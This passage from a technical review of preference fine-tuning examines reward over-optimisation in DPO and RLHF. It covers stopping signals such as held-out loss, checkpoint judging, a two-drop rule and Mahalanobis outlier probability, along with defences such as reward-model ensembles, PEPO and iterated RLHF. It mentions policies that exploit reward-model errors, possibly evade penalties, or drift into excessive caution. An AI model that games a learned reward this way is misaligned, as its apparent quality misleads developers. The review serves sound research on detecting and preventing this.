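The first modification addresses a problem called the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and one gradient step pushes down the third. The step lowers that token's logit and raises the other two in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the first token rises to 96% and the second falls to 4%. The second token loses more than half its probability even though the step did not penalise it, and it may well be the better choice. In a single choice between a preferred and a rejected token, the half of DPO's update that raises the preferred token would cancel this side effect.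 In longer answers, the two halves often apply to tokens that follow different text, so they may not cancel.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse this in a simplified model, a classifier whose features stay fixed. They split the model's error, meaning the difference between its probabilities and the label, into directions with different curvature λ, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. A small step that pushes down a rejected answer multiplies the error in each direction by about

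$$1 + c\,(\lambda - \rho\lambda^2)$$

Here $c$ is proportional to the learning rate, and ρ is zero for ordinary gradient descent. The error then grows fastest where the curvature is highest, and this growth concentrates probability on the most likely answer.

Sharpness-aware minimisation makes ρ positive. For each update, it takes a small trial step in the direction that increases the loss, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This reduces the growth of the error by a fraction ρλ, where λ is the curvature. With ρ = 0.5, the reduction is 20% in a direction with a curvature of 0.4 but only 2% in one with a curvature of 0.04. The method therefore holds back the most harmful updates and leaves the others almost unchanged. Luo and colleagues apply the trial step only to the last layer, which adds about 2 to 3% to the training time.

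In the paper's experiments, this change improved DPO on several tasks. Pythia 2.8B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, beat the dataset's preferred answers 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% for ordinary DPO. Mistral 7B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, though its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by less than a point. In a safety test, Gemma 2B refused 72.3% of harmful requests before DPO, 70.8% after ordinary DPO and 75.4% after the modified version.

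A larger trial step did not always improve results. With the largest step tested, the Pythia model trained on summaries did worse than with ordinary DPO.

For Mistral 7B, the modified optimiser reached nearly the same training loss as AdamW but a lower loss on held-out comparisons. Both versions used the same β, so their losses are comparable. This is closer to a fair test of whether the optimiser takes a better path than most of the evidence is, because the modified run had not simply stopped fitting the data earlier. However, the two versions were not compared at equal KL divergence, which would be a stronger test. Luo and colleagues also tried three sizes of the trial step for each task but kept the recommended settings for ordinary DPO, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

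The second modification changes the weight of individual tokens. *GAW-PO* describes a way to avoid penalising the useful parts of a rejected answer, such as the correct steps in a solution with one wrong number. Before training, the method computes the parameter change that would make each rejected token more likely and compares it with the change that would make preferred answers more likely. If the two point in similar directions, penalising the token would also make the preferred answers less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. The weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73, whereas ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

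At the common setting of β = 0.1, the reweighting made only a small difference. A 7B model from the Olmo 3 family averaged 39.9 over 11 benchmarks before preference fine-tuning, 41.0 after ordinary DPO and 42.0 after the reweighted version. The difference was much larger at β = 0.002, where ordinary DPO lost almost all its performance and the reweighted version reached its best average, 47.8. Ordinary DPO scored lower than this at every β in the comparison.

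The lower weights reduce the total penalty on rejected answers by roughly half, but their benefit does not come only from optimising less. Random or uniform weights with the same average gave worse results than the calculated weights, so it also mattered which tokens the method spared.

This result is the clearest sign that developers can avoid damage without weakening optimisation. A developer who responded to the collapse of ordinary DPO by raising β or stopping early would have kept the model intact but missed a gain of several points available at the same low β. However, the benchmarks in this experiment measure mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, not whether people would prefer the model's answers.

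The comparison also used a single learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, for both methods at every β. This is 20 times the rate in the original Zephyr recipe, and ordinary DPO might not have failed at a β of 0.002 with a lower rate. The two methods had the same β but not necessarily the same KL divergence, so the reweighted policy may have stayed closer to its starting point.

### Online training and the case for more optimisation

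The strongest argument against stopping early comes from comparisons of online and offline training. Offline methods such as ordinary DPO learn from a fixed set of preference data. Online methods repeatedly generate new answers with the current policy and score them with a reward model, so they optimise a learned score more actively. If weaker optimisation were generally safer, one might expect offline methods to produce better models.

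Studies from 2024 mostly found the opposite. Ivison, Wang and colleagues reported better results with PPO than with DPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Tang and colleagues also found an advantage for online training, and after testing several other explanations they concluded that feedback on a model's own answers is especially useful. But comparisons of PPO with DPO change several things at once, including the loss, the source of the answers and PPO's limit on each update, so they cannot show which of these made the difference.

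Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, removed most of these differences by using DPO for both kinds of training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. In the online version, the current policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons. Both versions used the same settings and number of steps, and GPT-4o judged the results.

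Online training produced better summaries. It also improved a model that had already completed a full run of ordinary DPO, and improved it more than a second pass through the original comparisons did. A developer who stopped after the first run would have missed this improvement, which required no new human judgements.

The advantage of online training is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy if policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The advantage must therefore come from something that this idealised setting leaves out.

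They tested several candidates:

- Additional samples might make the optimisation easier. But nearly tripling the amount of online training data, by adding new prompts, barely improved the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the DPO model when all the original comparisons came from a single policy.
- Online training might keep the policy closer to the reference policy. But both versions used the same form of regularisation, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty did not completely close the gap between DPO and online methods.

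Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests completely rules out its candidate explanation. But they found that an ordinary reward model predicted held-out human judgements better than DPO's implicit reward, even though both had learned from the same data. The ordinary model was also better at picking the best of several new summaries.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A rule for recognising good summaries can be fairly simple, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from limited data. DPO has the more complicated task of learning to write good summaries directly from the comparisons. Online training first finds a simple rule and then searches for a policy that does well by it, so it considers only policies that are best under some simple rule. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose between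 the policy's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the policy's size.

If this is right, implicit regularisation helps preference fine-tuning while the reward model is learning. Azar and colleagues similarly suggest that RLHF benefits from an underfitted reward model, although a simple rule is not the same as an underfitted one. Once the reward model has learned a good rule, optimising the policy only weakly would waste part of it. A simple rule can also be wrong, as with a bias towards longer answers.

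Swamy and colleagues did not train until quality fell, so their experiment supports only one more round of optimisation. Policies trained for the same number of steps may also move different distances from the reference policy. As a check that did not depend on GPT-4o, they scored the policies on a combination of how well they fitted the human comparisons and how far they had moved from the reference policy. The additional online round improved this score too, so the better fit apparently outweighed any extra movement.

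The additional online round also differed from the second offline pass by using the finished DPO model as its new reference policy, which amounts to a reference reset. Ackermann and colleagues found that such resets can improve the gold reward even when the theoretical optimum stays the same, so some of the advantage that Swamy and colleagues attribute to the reward model may come from the reset. A second offline pass that also reset the reference policy would help to separate the two effects.

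## How to tell when to stop

Longer training helps some runs and harms others. To stop at the right point, a developer needs a signal that is available during training and gets worse when true quality does. The training loss is unsuitable because it usually keeps falling after quality has peaked. The angle-based stopping rule requires an upper bound on the reward model's error, and nobody knows how to obtain one for a language model.

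A developer who has saved checkpoints can notice a decline late, even after the run has ended, and still go back to the best checkpoint, though the extra training wastes some compute. Stopping too soon is a worse mistake, because the better model is never trained.

### Loss on held-out comparisons

Classical early stopping uses the loss on data kept out of training. For DPO this is cheap to compute, since the model only has to score existing answers. Mahadik and colleagues tested whether this loss could identify the best settings in their grid of learning rates and values of β. After each run they computed the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. At each model size they took the setting with the lowest loss and calculated its regret:

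$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

A regret of 0 means that the setting with the lowest loss was the best one, and 1 means that it was the worst. Regret averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on automatically scored ones over five model sizes. Choosing at random would give 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between best and worst. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss scored worst on chat. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and high scores was 0.18 for chat and 0.10 for the automatically scored benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

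One reason is that losses at different values of β are not comparable. But even when Mahadik and colleagues compared only learning rates at the same β, the correlation between loss and overall score ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. Each comparison involved only a few learning rates, so these figures are rough.

In a preliminary experiment, held-out loss was a better guide to performance on automatically scored benchmarks than on chat. An automatic search tried 20 settings for each model size to find the one with the lowest held-out loss. The setting it found had an average regret of 0.16 on the automatically scored benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. For the 4B model, that setting ranked first on those benchmarks but 16th out of 19 on chat. These runs covered a different range of settings and started from different checkpoints, so their regrets are not directly comparable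 with those from the main grid.

The results above concern the choice between finished runs. Barla and colleagues looked at checkpoints within a run, which is closer to the question of when to stop. They plotted held-out loss and win rate during DPO training and found that higher losses went with higher win rates. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have missed the best checkpoint.

### How the loss can rise while answers improve

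Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Judges choose the better answer in 70% of comparisons. The expected DPO loss on new comparisons is then

$$0.7\,\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\big)+0.3\,\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\big)$$

where Δ is the margin in favour of the better answer. With β = 1, the loss and the policy change as follows:

| Margin | How often the policy gives the better answer | Held-out loss |
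|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.727 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.949 |

The loss is lowest when the implicit reward predicts the judges' choices with the right confidence, here 70%. Users want the better answer every time, so widening the margin beyond 0.85 improves the answers but raises the loss. By a margin of 2, the loss is higher than before training. Most of the increase comes from the 30% of comparisons in which the judge chose the worse answer. At a margin of 3, each of these contributes 3.05 to the loss, compared with 0.05 for each of the others.

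Training can easily go past the point where the held-out loss is lowest, because a training pair usually has only one judgement, so its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, the held-out loss is lowest at a margin of about 8.5, which is too small to overturn a strong preference in the reference policy for the worse answer.

The loss can also fall while the policy gets worse. It depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset, so it does not show whether the policy is moving probability to bad answers outside the dataset. Whether the loss rises or falls is therefore only weak evidence of whether the policy is over-optimised.

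### Other numbers in the training log

Training software usually records several other quantities that developers could use as a stopping signal. One is reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. It avoids the problem of confidence, because multiplying every margin by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. For the two smallest models in the study by Mahadik and colleagues, ranking learning rates by accuracy on the training data gave almost the same order as ranking them by benchmark results, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00 at fixed β. For the three larger models, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

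Accuracy on the training pairs can also reach its ceiling while the model is still improving. Zephyr's accuracy did so after one pass through the data, but its chat scores kept rising for two more.

The average margin has no ceiling in DPO, so using it to decide when to stop requires a threshold. A threshold from one run may not suit another, because the margin a run reaches varies widely with β. Finding the best margin for RePO required training and judging several models.

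Another simple rule is to stop when the implicit reward of the preferred answers turns negative, but this can happen almost as soon as training begins, even in a run that is improving. How far the reward falls would be more informative than its sign. A fall much larger than the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one would suggest that the policy is moving away from the preferred answers in particular.

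### Judging the checkpoints

A more direct approach is to have each checkpoint answer some prompts and let a judge compare the answers. Barla and colleagues reject this option because, they write, "it is impossible to monitor the generation quality" during training. They conclude that early stopping cannot solve over-optimisation.

Their own experiments suggest otherwise. They found the peak in DPO's win rate by judging each checkpoint's answers to 805 prompts after every epoch. For an 8B model, this took about 30 minutes on one type of GPU and 75 minutes on an older one, while an epoch of training took 3.6 hours. Judging once per epoch would add between a seventh and a third to the training time. When they compared their own method, PEPO, with two rivals, they reported each method at its best epoch, which is a form of checkpoint selection by win rate. Their evidence counts against using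 held-out loss to decide when to stop, but not against early stopping in general.

The time evaluation takes is a more serious objection when quality peaks within a single pass, as it did in some of the Pythia runs. Ten evaluations per pass at 30 minutes each would take longer than the training. A developer could use fewer prompts, but the scores would be noisier. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated checkpoints about every 10% of training, using 11 benchmarks and two judges for the chat benchmarks. Evaluation took 29% of their total computing time, so frequent checks are feasible but require a lot of computing.

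In these checks, the ranking of the settings after about 30% of training already resembled the final one. For the 4B model, the setting that led at this point was also the best at the end, while reusing the best setting from the 1.7B model would have meant choosing the worst one for the 4B model. The rankings may have settled early partly because of the learning rate, which rose over the first tenth of training and then fell steadily to zero. The first 30% of steps therefore accounted for about 46% of the learning rate summed over all steps.

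Early rankings can also be unstable. On UltraFeedback, the correlation between the early and final chat rankings for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 after 96 steps, but 0.72 after 144. For a 1B Llama model, the setting that finished best first took the lead at step 1,400 and had lost it again at the last checkpoint before the end. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early scores to decide which runs to train further, and not as a fixed stopping rule. Their figures compare settings at the same step, so they do not show how reliably a judge can find the peak within one run.

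When to stop depends partly on which model judges the answers. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models from different developers, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, judge the same answers. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the two judges' overall rankings of nine settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. For the 0.6B model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little for either judge to rank them reliably. Correlations on individual benchmarks were often lower, such as 0.45 on one benchmark for the 14B model. Averaging several benchmarks seems to cancel out some of the differences between the judges.

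Averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share, such as a bias towards long answers. Different benchmarks can also give conflicting results about whether a run is improving. In Li and colleagues' GRPO run, a developer would have stopped early based on AlpacaEval but kept going based on Arena-Hard-Auto.

### Stopping after two drops

Even with a good judge, the score will sometimes fall by chance, so the developer needs a rule for telling a real decline from noise. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose ending a run after two consecutive drops in its evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for cloud platforms where many customers share GPUs, so that stopping a run past its peak frees GPUs for other runs.

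They tested it in a simulation with 200 fine-tuning jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs. In about 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, which they call healthy, it kept rising apart from some noise. The simulated training loss levelled off at around the same point in both kinds of run.

Two simpler rules served as baselines. One stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of the way through. The other stopped a run when its training loss had improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that really were of the declining kind, and recall is the share of declining runs that the rule stopped:

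| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Two drops in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The fixed rule treats all runs the same, so its precision is the share of RLHF runs that decline. The loss rule has almost the same precision, so it does no better than stopping RLHF runs at random. This is because the simulation was designed so that the loss behaves the same way in both kinds of run. The common practice of stopping DPO after one pass is also a fixed rule and has the same weakness.

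Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as the rate among healthy RLHF runs, but this cannot be right, because a rule that stops every RLHF run would then have a rate of 100%. The figures fit a rate over all jobs that do not decline, including the other kinds of fine-tuning in the simulation. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the two-drop rule's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

The larger problem is that the simulation defines a bad run as one whose evaluation score falls, which is exactly what the rule looks for. The 98% precision therefore measures how well the rule tells falling curves from rising ones when the scores are noisy, not how often a real evaluation score falls when true quality does. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records.

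Even within the simulation, evaluation noise made a large difference. When its standard deviation was 0.05, precision was 91% and recall 89%. At 0.12 they fell to 81% and 70%. For comparison, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.018 with 805 prompts and 0.05 with 100. The simulated scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak, so a shallower decline would be harder to detect.

A run that levels off would trigger the rule far more often than the simulated healthy runs did. If a score has stopped changing except for independent noise, the six possible orders of any three successive scores are equally likely, and one of them is two drops in a row. Over six checkpoints, the chance of seeing two drops in a row at least once is about 52%. Stopping then does little harm if the run has finished improving, because the developer keeps the best checkpoint, but it misses further improvement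 if quality is still rising too slowly to stand out from the noise.

Requiring more drops reduces false alarms but delays the decision. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the rule stopped 127 runs when it required one drop, 93 when it required two and 57 when it required three. When it required four, it stopped only 2, because few runs had enough evaluations left after their peak. The second drop usually came near the end of the run, so the two-drop rule saved only 10% of the planned compute. Evaluating every 5% of the run raised this to 24%, while evaluating every 30% reduced it to less than 1%. For a developer with one run and plenty of storage, it may be simpler to finish the run and then choose a checkpoint.

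### Outliers inside the reward model

An alternative to having judges read the finished answers is to look for answers that are unusual in the reward model's internal representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) do this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* with a measure called Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

It requires a special kind of reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. A small network then computes the reward from that list alone. Training rewards correct predictions of the judges' choices but penalises the amount of information the list carries about the answer. The aim is to keep only features that matter for preferences.

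Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer passes answers from the starting model through InfoRM and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of their lists. For a later answer with list $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2=(s-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer is from the mean of the starting model's answers, relative to how much those answers usually vary in each direction. Suppose two numbers describe each answer, and they vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that is 2 away from the mean on the first number has a squared distance of 4. An answer that is only 0.5 away on the second has a squared distance of 25, because the starting model's answers hardly vary on that number.

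If the starting model's lists follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ has a known distribution, so the developer can calculate how unlikely each value is. If each list has two numbers, for example, only 1% of the starting model's answers would have a squared distance above 9.2. MOP is the share of the trained policy's answers above such a threshold. It should start near 1% and rise as more answers become unusual. Miao and colleagues transform the lists and remove extreme examples to make them closer to normal, so the actual starting share may differ from 1%.

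Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 flagged answers that showed signs of over-optimisation, such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the point. These answers lay much further from the starting model's answers than normal ones did. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the win rates of such policies, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. They therefore propose MOP as a trigger for early stopping.

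MOP has an advantage over the KL divergence, which also grows when the policy changes its wording in ways that do not affect quality. MOP also needs no judge during training. But the check used GPT-4 to look for known kinds of failure, so it provides little evidence of how MOP would respond to a new kind. Ordinary reward models cannot supply the measure, because outliers in their internal representations did not reliably correspond to bad answers.

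Any distance of this kind is also limited in how well it can separate good answers from bad ones. InfoRM computes the reward from the list alone, so an answer with a higher reward than any of the starting model's answers must also have a list that differs from all of theirs. A real improvement could therefore look like an outlier. If the starting model already had a bad habit that InfoRM rewards, answers that show more of that habit might not look unusual.

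### Signals outside the gradient

Any of these measures could be a penalty in the training objective instead of a stopping signal. There is an argument for using them only to choose a checkpoint, because the policy is then not trained to score well on them. With a penalty in the objective, every update favours policies that combine a high reward with a low penalty. If some bad answers score well on both, training will tend to find them, and the penalty will stay low while quality falls.

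Miao and colleagues used the same distance in both ways, so their work is a useful test of the argument. In some runs, they subtracted a multiple of each answer's Mahalanobis distance from its reward. These runs had a very low MOP, but that is weak evidence of quality because training had directly reduced the distance.

GPT-4's comparisons are more independent evidence, and they favour the penalty. For Llama 2 7B on a set of safety prompts, the policy trained with the distance penalty won 41% of comparisons against one trained on InfoRM's reward alone and lost 18%. On a set of helpfulness prompts, it won 57% against a policy trained with a KL penalty and lost 13%. The penalty did more good than harm at this amount of training, but it is still unknown whether a policy would learn to evade it under much stronger optimisation.

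Keeping a signal out of the gradient also gives only partial protection, because using it to choose a checkpoint is itself a form of optimisation. Picking the best of ten checkpoints is much like best-of-n with n = 10. This optimisation is weak, since a choice among ten conveys at most 3.3 bits from the signal, whereas a penalty contributes to every one of perhaps 2,000 updates. But the number of candidates multiplies when each of several settings has its own checkpoints. In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, the grid for the 4B model had 18 settings with 11 checkpoints each, or 198 candidates.

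The more checkpoints there are to choose from, the more the highest score tends to overstate the winner's true win rate. Suppose every checkpoint has a true win rate of 50% and the judge compares answers to 805 prompts. If the errors are independent, the best of ten checkpoints will appear to win about 52.7% of the time, and the best of 198 about 54.8%. Selecting on random noise like this does not make the chosen model worse than one picked at random.

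A stopping signal protects against the reward model's errors only to the extent that it does not share them, and selecting a checkpoint with a biased signal can do harm. If the judge and the reward model both score long answers too highly, training on the reward model also raises the judge's scores, even though those scores never enter the gradient. The developer then picks the checkpoint that has moved furthest towards long answers.

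A developer can combine a penalty with a separate stopping signal, which gave Ackermann and colleagues better results than early stopping alone. The developer can then measure the selected checkpoint's quality on new prompts, preferably with human judges or a language model not used in training or selection.

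## Early stopping compared with other defences

Early stopping can only select a model that training has produced. Some other defences change what training produces, so they could outperform even perfectly timed stopping.

Suppose that under ordinary training, true quality rises to 1.0 as KL divergence grows, then falls to 0.6 by the end of the run. A developer who stops at the peak gets 1.0. If quality under a new method also rises to 1.0 but then stays level, the final model is two-thirds better than the final model from ordinary training, but no better than that run's best checkpoint. If quality under the new method rises to 1.3 instead, no stopping point in ordinary training can match it.

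Many papers compare a new method with the baseline only at the final checkpoint, after over-optimisation has made the baseline worse. The new method then shows a large lead whether it reaches a higher peak quality or only prevents the decline after the peak. Preventing the decline is still useful, because the developer no longer has to find the best checkpoint. But the method produces a better model than well-timed early stopping only if its quality rises above the baseline's peak.

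### Ensembles of reward models

One way to guard against a reward model's mistakes is to train several and distrust the scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. A made-up example shows the difference:

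| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If one model badly overrates answer A, the mean still favours A, while the other two rules favour B.

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree about that much. At n = 12,500, the largest n tested for best-of-n, answers chosen by ensembles of small reward models had a gold reward about 30% higher than those chosen by single models had on average, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. With noisy labels, choosing answers by the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules prevented this.

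The answers differ less than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the ensemble's answer had the higher gold score on only about 58% of prompts. Part of the 75% reflects how far the single models had declined by n = 12,500, which a smaller n would have avoided. The 30% is better evidence that ensembles raise the curve. Without label noise, Coste and colleagues found over-optimisation hard to observe at these values of n, so the single models were probably not far past their peaks.

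With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty by itself just stopped the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. If that was also true here, β = 0.2 probably stopped it well before the peak. A small penalty may have been enough for the ensembles because their curve was already flatter. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level, and the paper concludes that ensembling "removes the need for early stopping".

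The paper has no early-stopped baseline. It compares gold rewards after a fixed number of steps, usually 3,000. The researchers chose the penalty that gave each method its best final result, which partly substitutes for early stopping. The experiment therefore shows that cautious ensembles flatten the gold-reward curve under PPO, but not how much they improve on a single model's best checkpoint.

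Dai and colleagues later tested both cautious rules with four reward models and still saw over-optimisation. They argue that all the models in an ensemble can make the same mistake on unfamiliar answers. A bias in the comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers, poses a similar problem because models trained on the same data are all likely to learn it. Their scores for long answers will then differ little, however wrong those scores are.

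### A supervised loss as a guard against uncertain rewards

Caution can also be part of the objective, without a separate ensemble. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the fact that many reward models fit a finite dataset almost equally well. They look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\,\Big\{\kappa\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

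Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, and κ is a weight. The minimising reward model fits the comparisons fairly well but scores the policy's answers low relative to a baseline policy's. The baseline is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between rewards.

This looks difficult to optimise, but it simplifies in three steps:

1. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, such as convexity, the maximum and minimum can trade places without changing the resulting policy.
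2. For any fixed reward model, the best policy is then the KL-penalised optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$.
3. Writing the reward in terms of this policy, as DPO does, cancels the term with $Z$.

If the baseline policy's answers are the preferred answers in the dataset, what remains, up to a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\kappa\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

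The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the preferred answers. It distinguishes between policies that DPO's loss treats as equal. In the earlier example, both trained policies were 10 times as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one, but the first gave the preferred answer 72.7% of the time and the second only 4%. The supervised loss is 0.32 for the first and 3.22 for the second.

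Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the optimal policy's true reward can fall below that of any competing policy. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. It depends on the competing policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and on how well the data cover the competing policy's answers, rather than every possible answer. It also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 445 even for $R = 3$, so the theorem describes how the error shrinks but gives no practical limit for a real dataset.

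They tested the method with the training recipes for two public Zephyr models, and kept DPO's other settings unchanged:

| | DPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B: win rate against the other method | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Mistral 7B: MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 7B: win rate against the other method | 46.0% | 54.0% |
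| Gemma 7B: MT-Bench | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma 7B: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The gains are consistent but small. The direct comparisons used 150 prompts each, so the win rates have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. They compared finished runs and included no early-stopped DPO model. A better DPO checkpoint could plausibly have closed gaps of this size. Liu and colleagues also note that preferred answers stayed more likely with the supervised loss than without it. But the loss directly rewards this, and preferred answers can become less likely even in a run that is improving.

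The supervised loss also does not solve one problem caused by scarce data. In the paper's example, the dataset has one comparison among three possible answers, and the best policy under the combined loss always gives the preferred answer. If the judge made a mistake, the policy always gives the wrong one. Early stopping limits how far a single judgement can move the policy, so it could still help alongside this loss.

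### An ensemble of policies

PEPO, the method from Barla and colleagues, uses an ensemble but no reward model. It splits the comparisons into two or more separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To save memory, the policies share one frozen model and differ only in small added matrices. When the ensemble generates an answer, it gives each next token the lowest probability any policy gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

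For example, suppose two policies give three tokens these probabilities:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Lowest, rescaled | 83% | 14% | 3% |

Only Policy 1 gives Token 3 much probability, perhaps because of a few odd comparisons in its share of the data, so the ensemble rarely generates that token.

Like the guarantee for the supervised loss, PEPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than all policies. It also does not require knowing how the answers in the dataset were generated. However, Barla and colleagues prove it only when every prompt and answer has its own parameter, and the amount of data required grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Language models have far too many possible answers for this guarantee to be useful.

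One of their simulations shows a weakness of methods that rely on staying close to the reference policy. The best of three answers made up 93% of the data, but the reference policy almost always gave a bad answer and gave the best one only 0.025% of the time. A rival method, χ²PO, failed because it penalises answers that become much more likely than they were under the reference policy, and this penalty applied to the best answer despite the ample data on it. PEPO found that answer once it had enough data. Stopping early would presumably have failed too, since it would have kept the policy close to the reference policy.

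In the experiments with language models, DPO's win rate rose and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with χ²PO and with DPO plus a supervised loss, using each method's best epoch. The win rates are against the starting model:

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

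This in effect stops each method early, at its highest win rate on the test prompts, so PEPO's lead does not come from its rivals having trained for too long. The comparison omits ordinary DPO, though a graph shows its win rate at each epoch. The supervised loss used here trained the model to imitate rejected answers as well as preferred ones, unlike the version that Liu and colleagues tested. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence against their method.

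Weaker optimisation may also partly explain PEPO's level curve. With three policies, each is trained on a third of the data, so it takes three epochs to receive as many updates as ordinary DPO makes in one. Comparing PEPO and DPO at equal numbers of updates would help separate this effect from the benefit of combining the policies.

PEPO also has a practical drawback compared with early stopping, which produces an ordinary checkpoint. PEPO produces a set of policies that must all run whenever the system writes an answer, and developers cannot train them further as a single model.

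### Fresh comparisons

Because a reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, developers can collect comparisons between the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

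The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each new reward model. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues provide one of the clearest cases of a defence that achieves something early stopping cannot. They had no early-stopped baseline, but they plotted gold reward against KL divergence for whole runs. The curve shifted upwards from round to round, so later rounds offered better models than stopping at any point in the first round could.

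Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. That dataset grows every round, so some of the gain must come from having more data. But using recent data also helped. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts led to much better policies at high KL divergences, even though they had no more data than the first reward model.

Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most robust choice. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, early damage persisted. These policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

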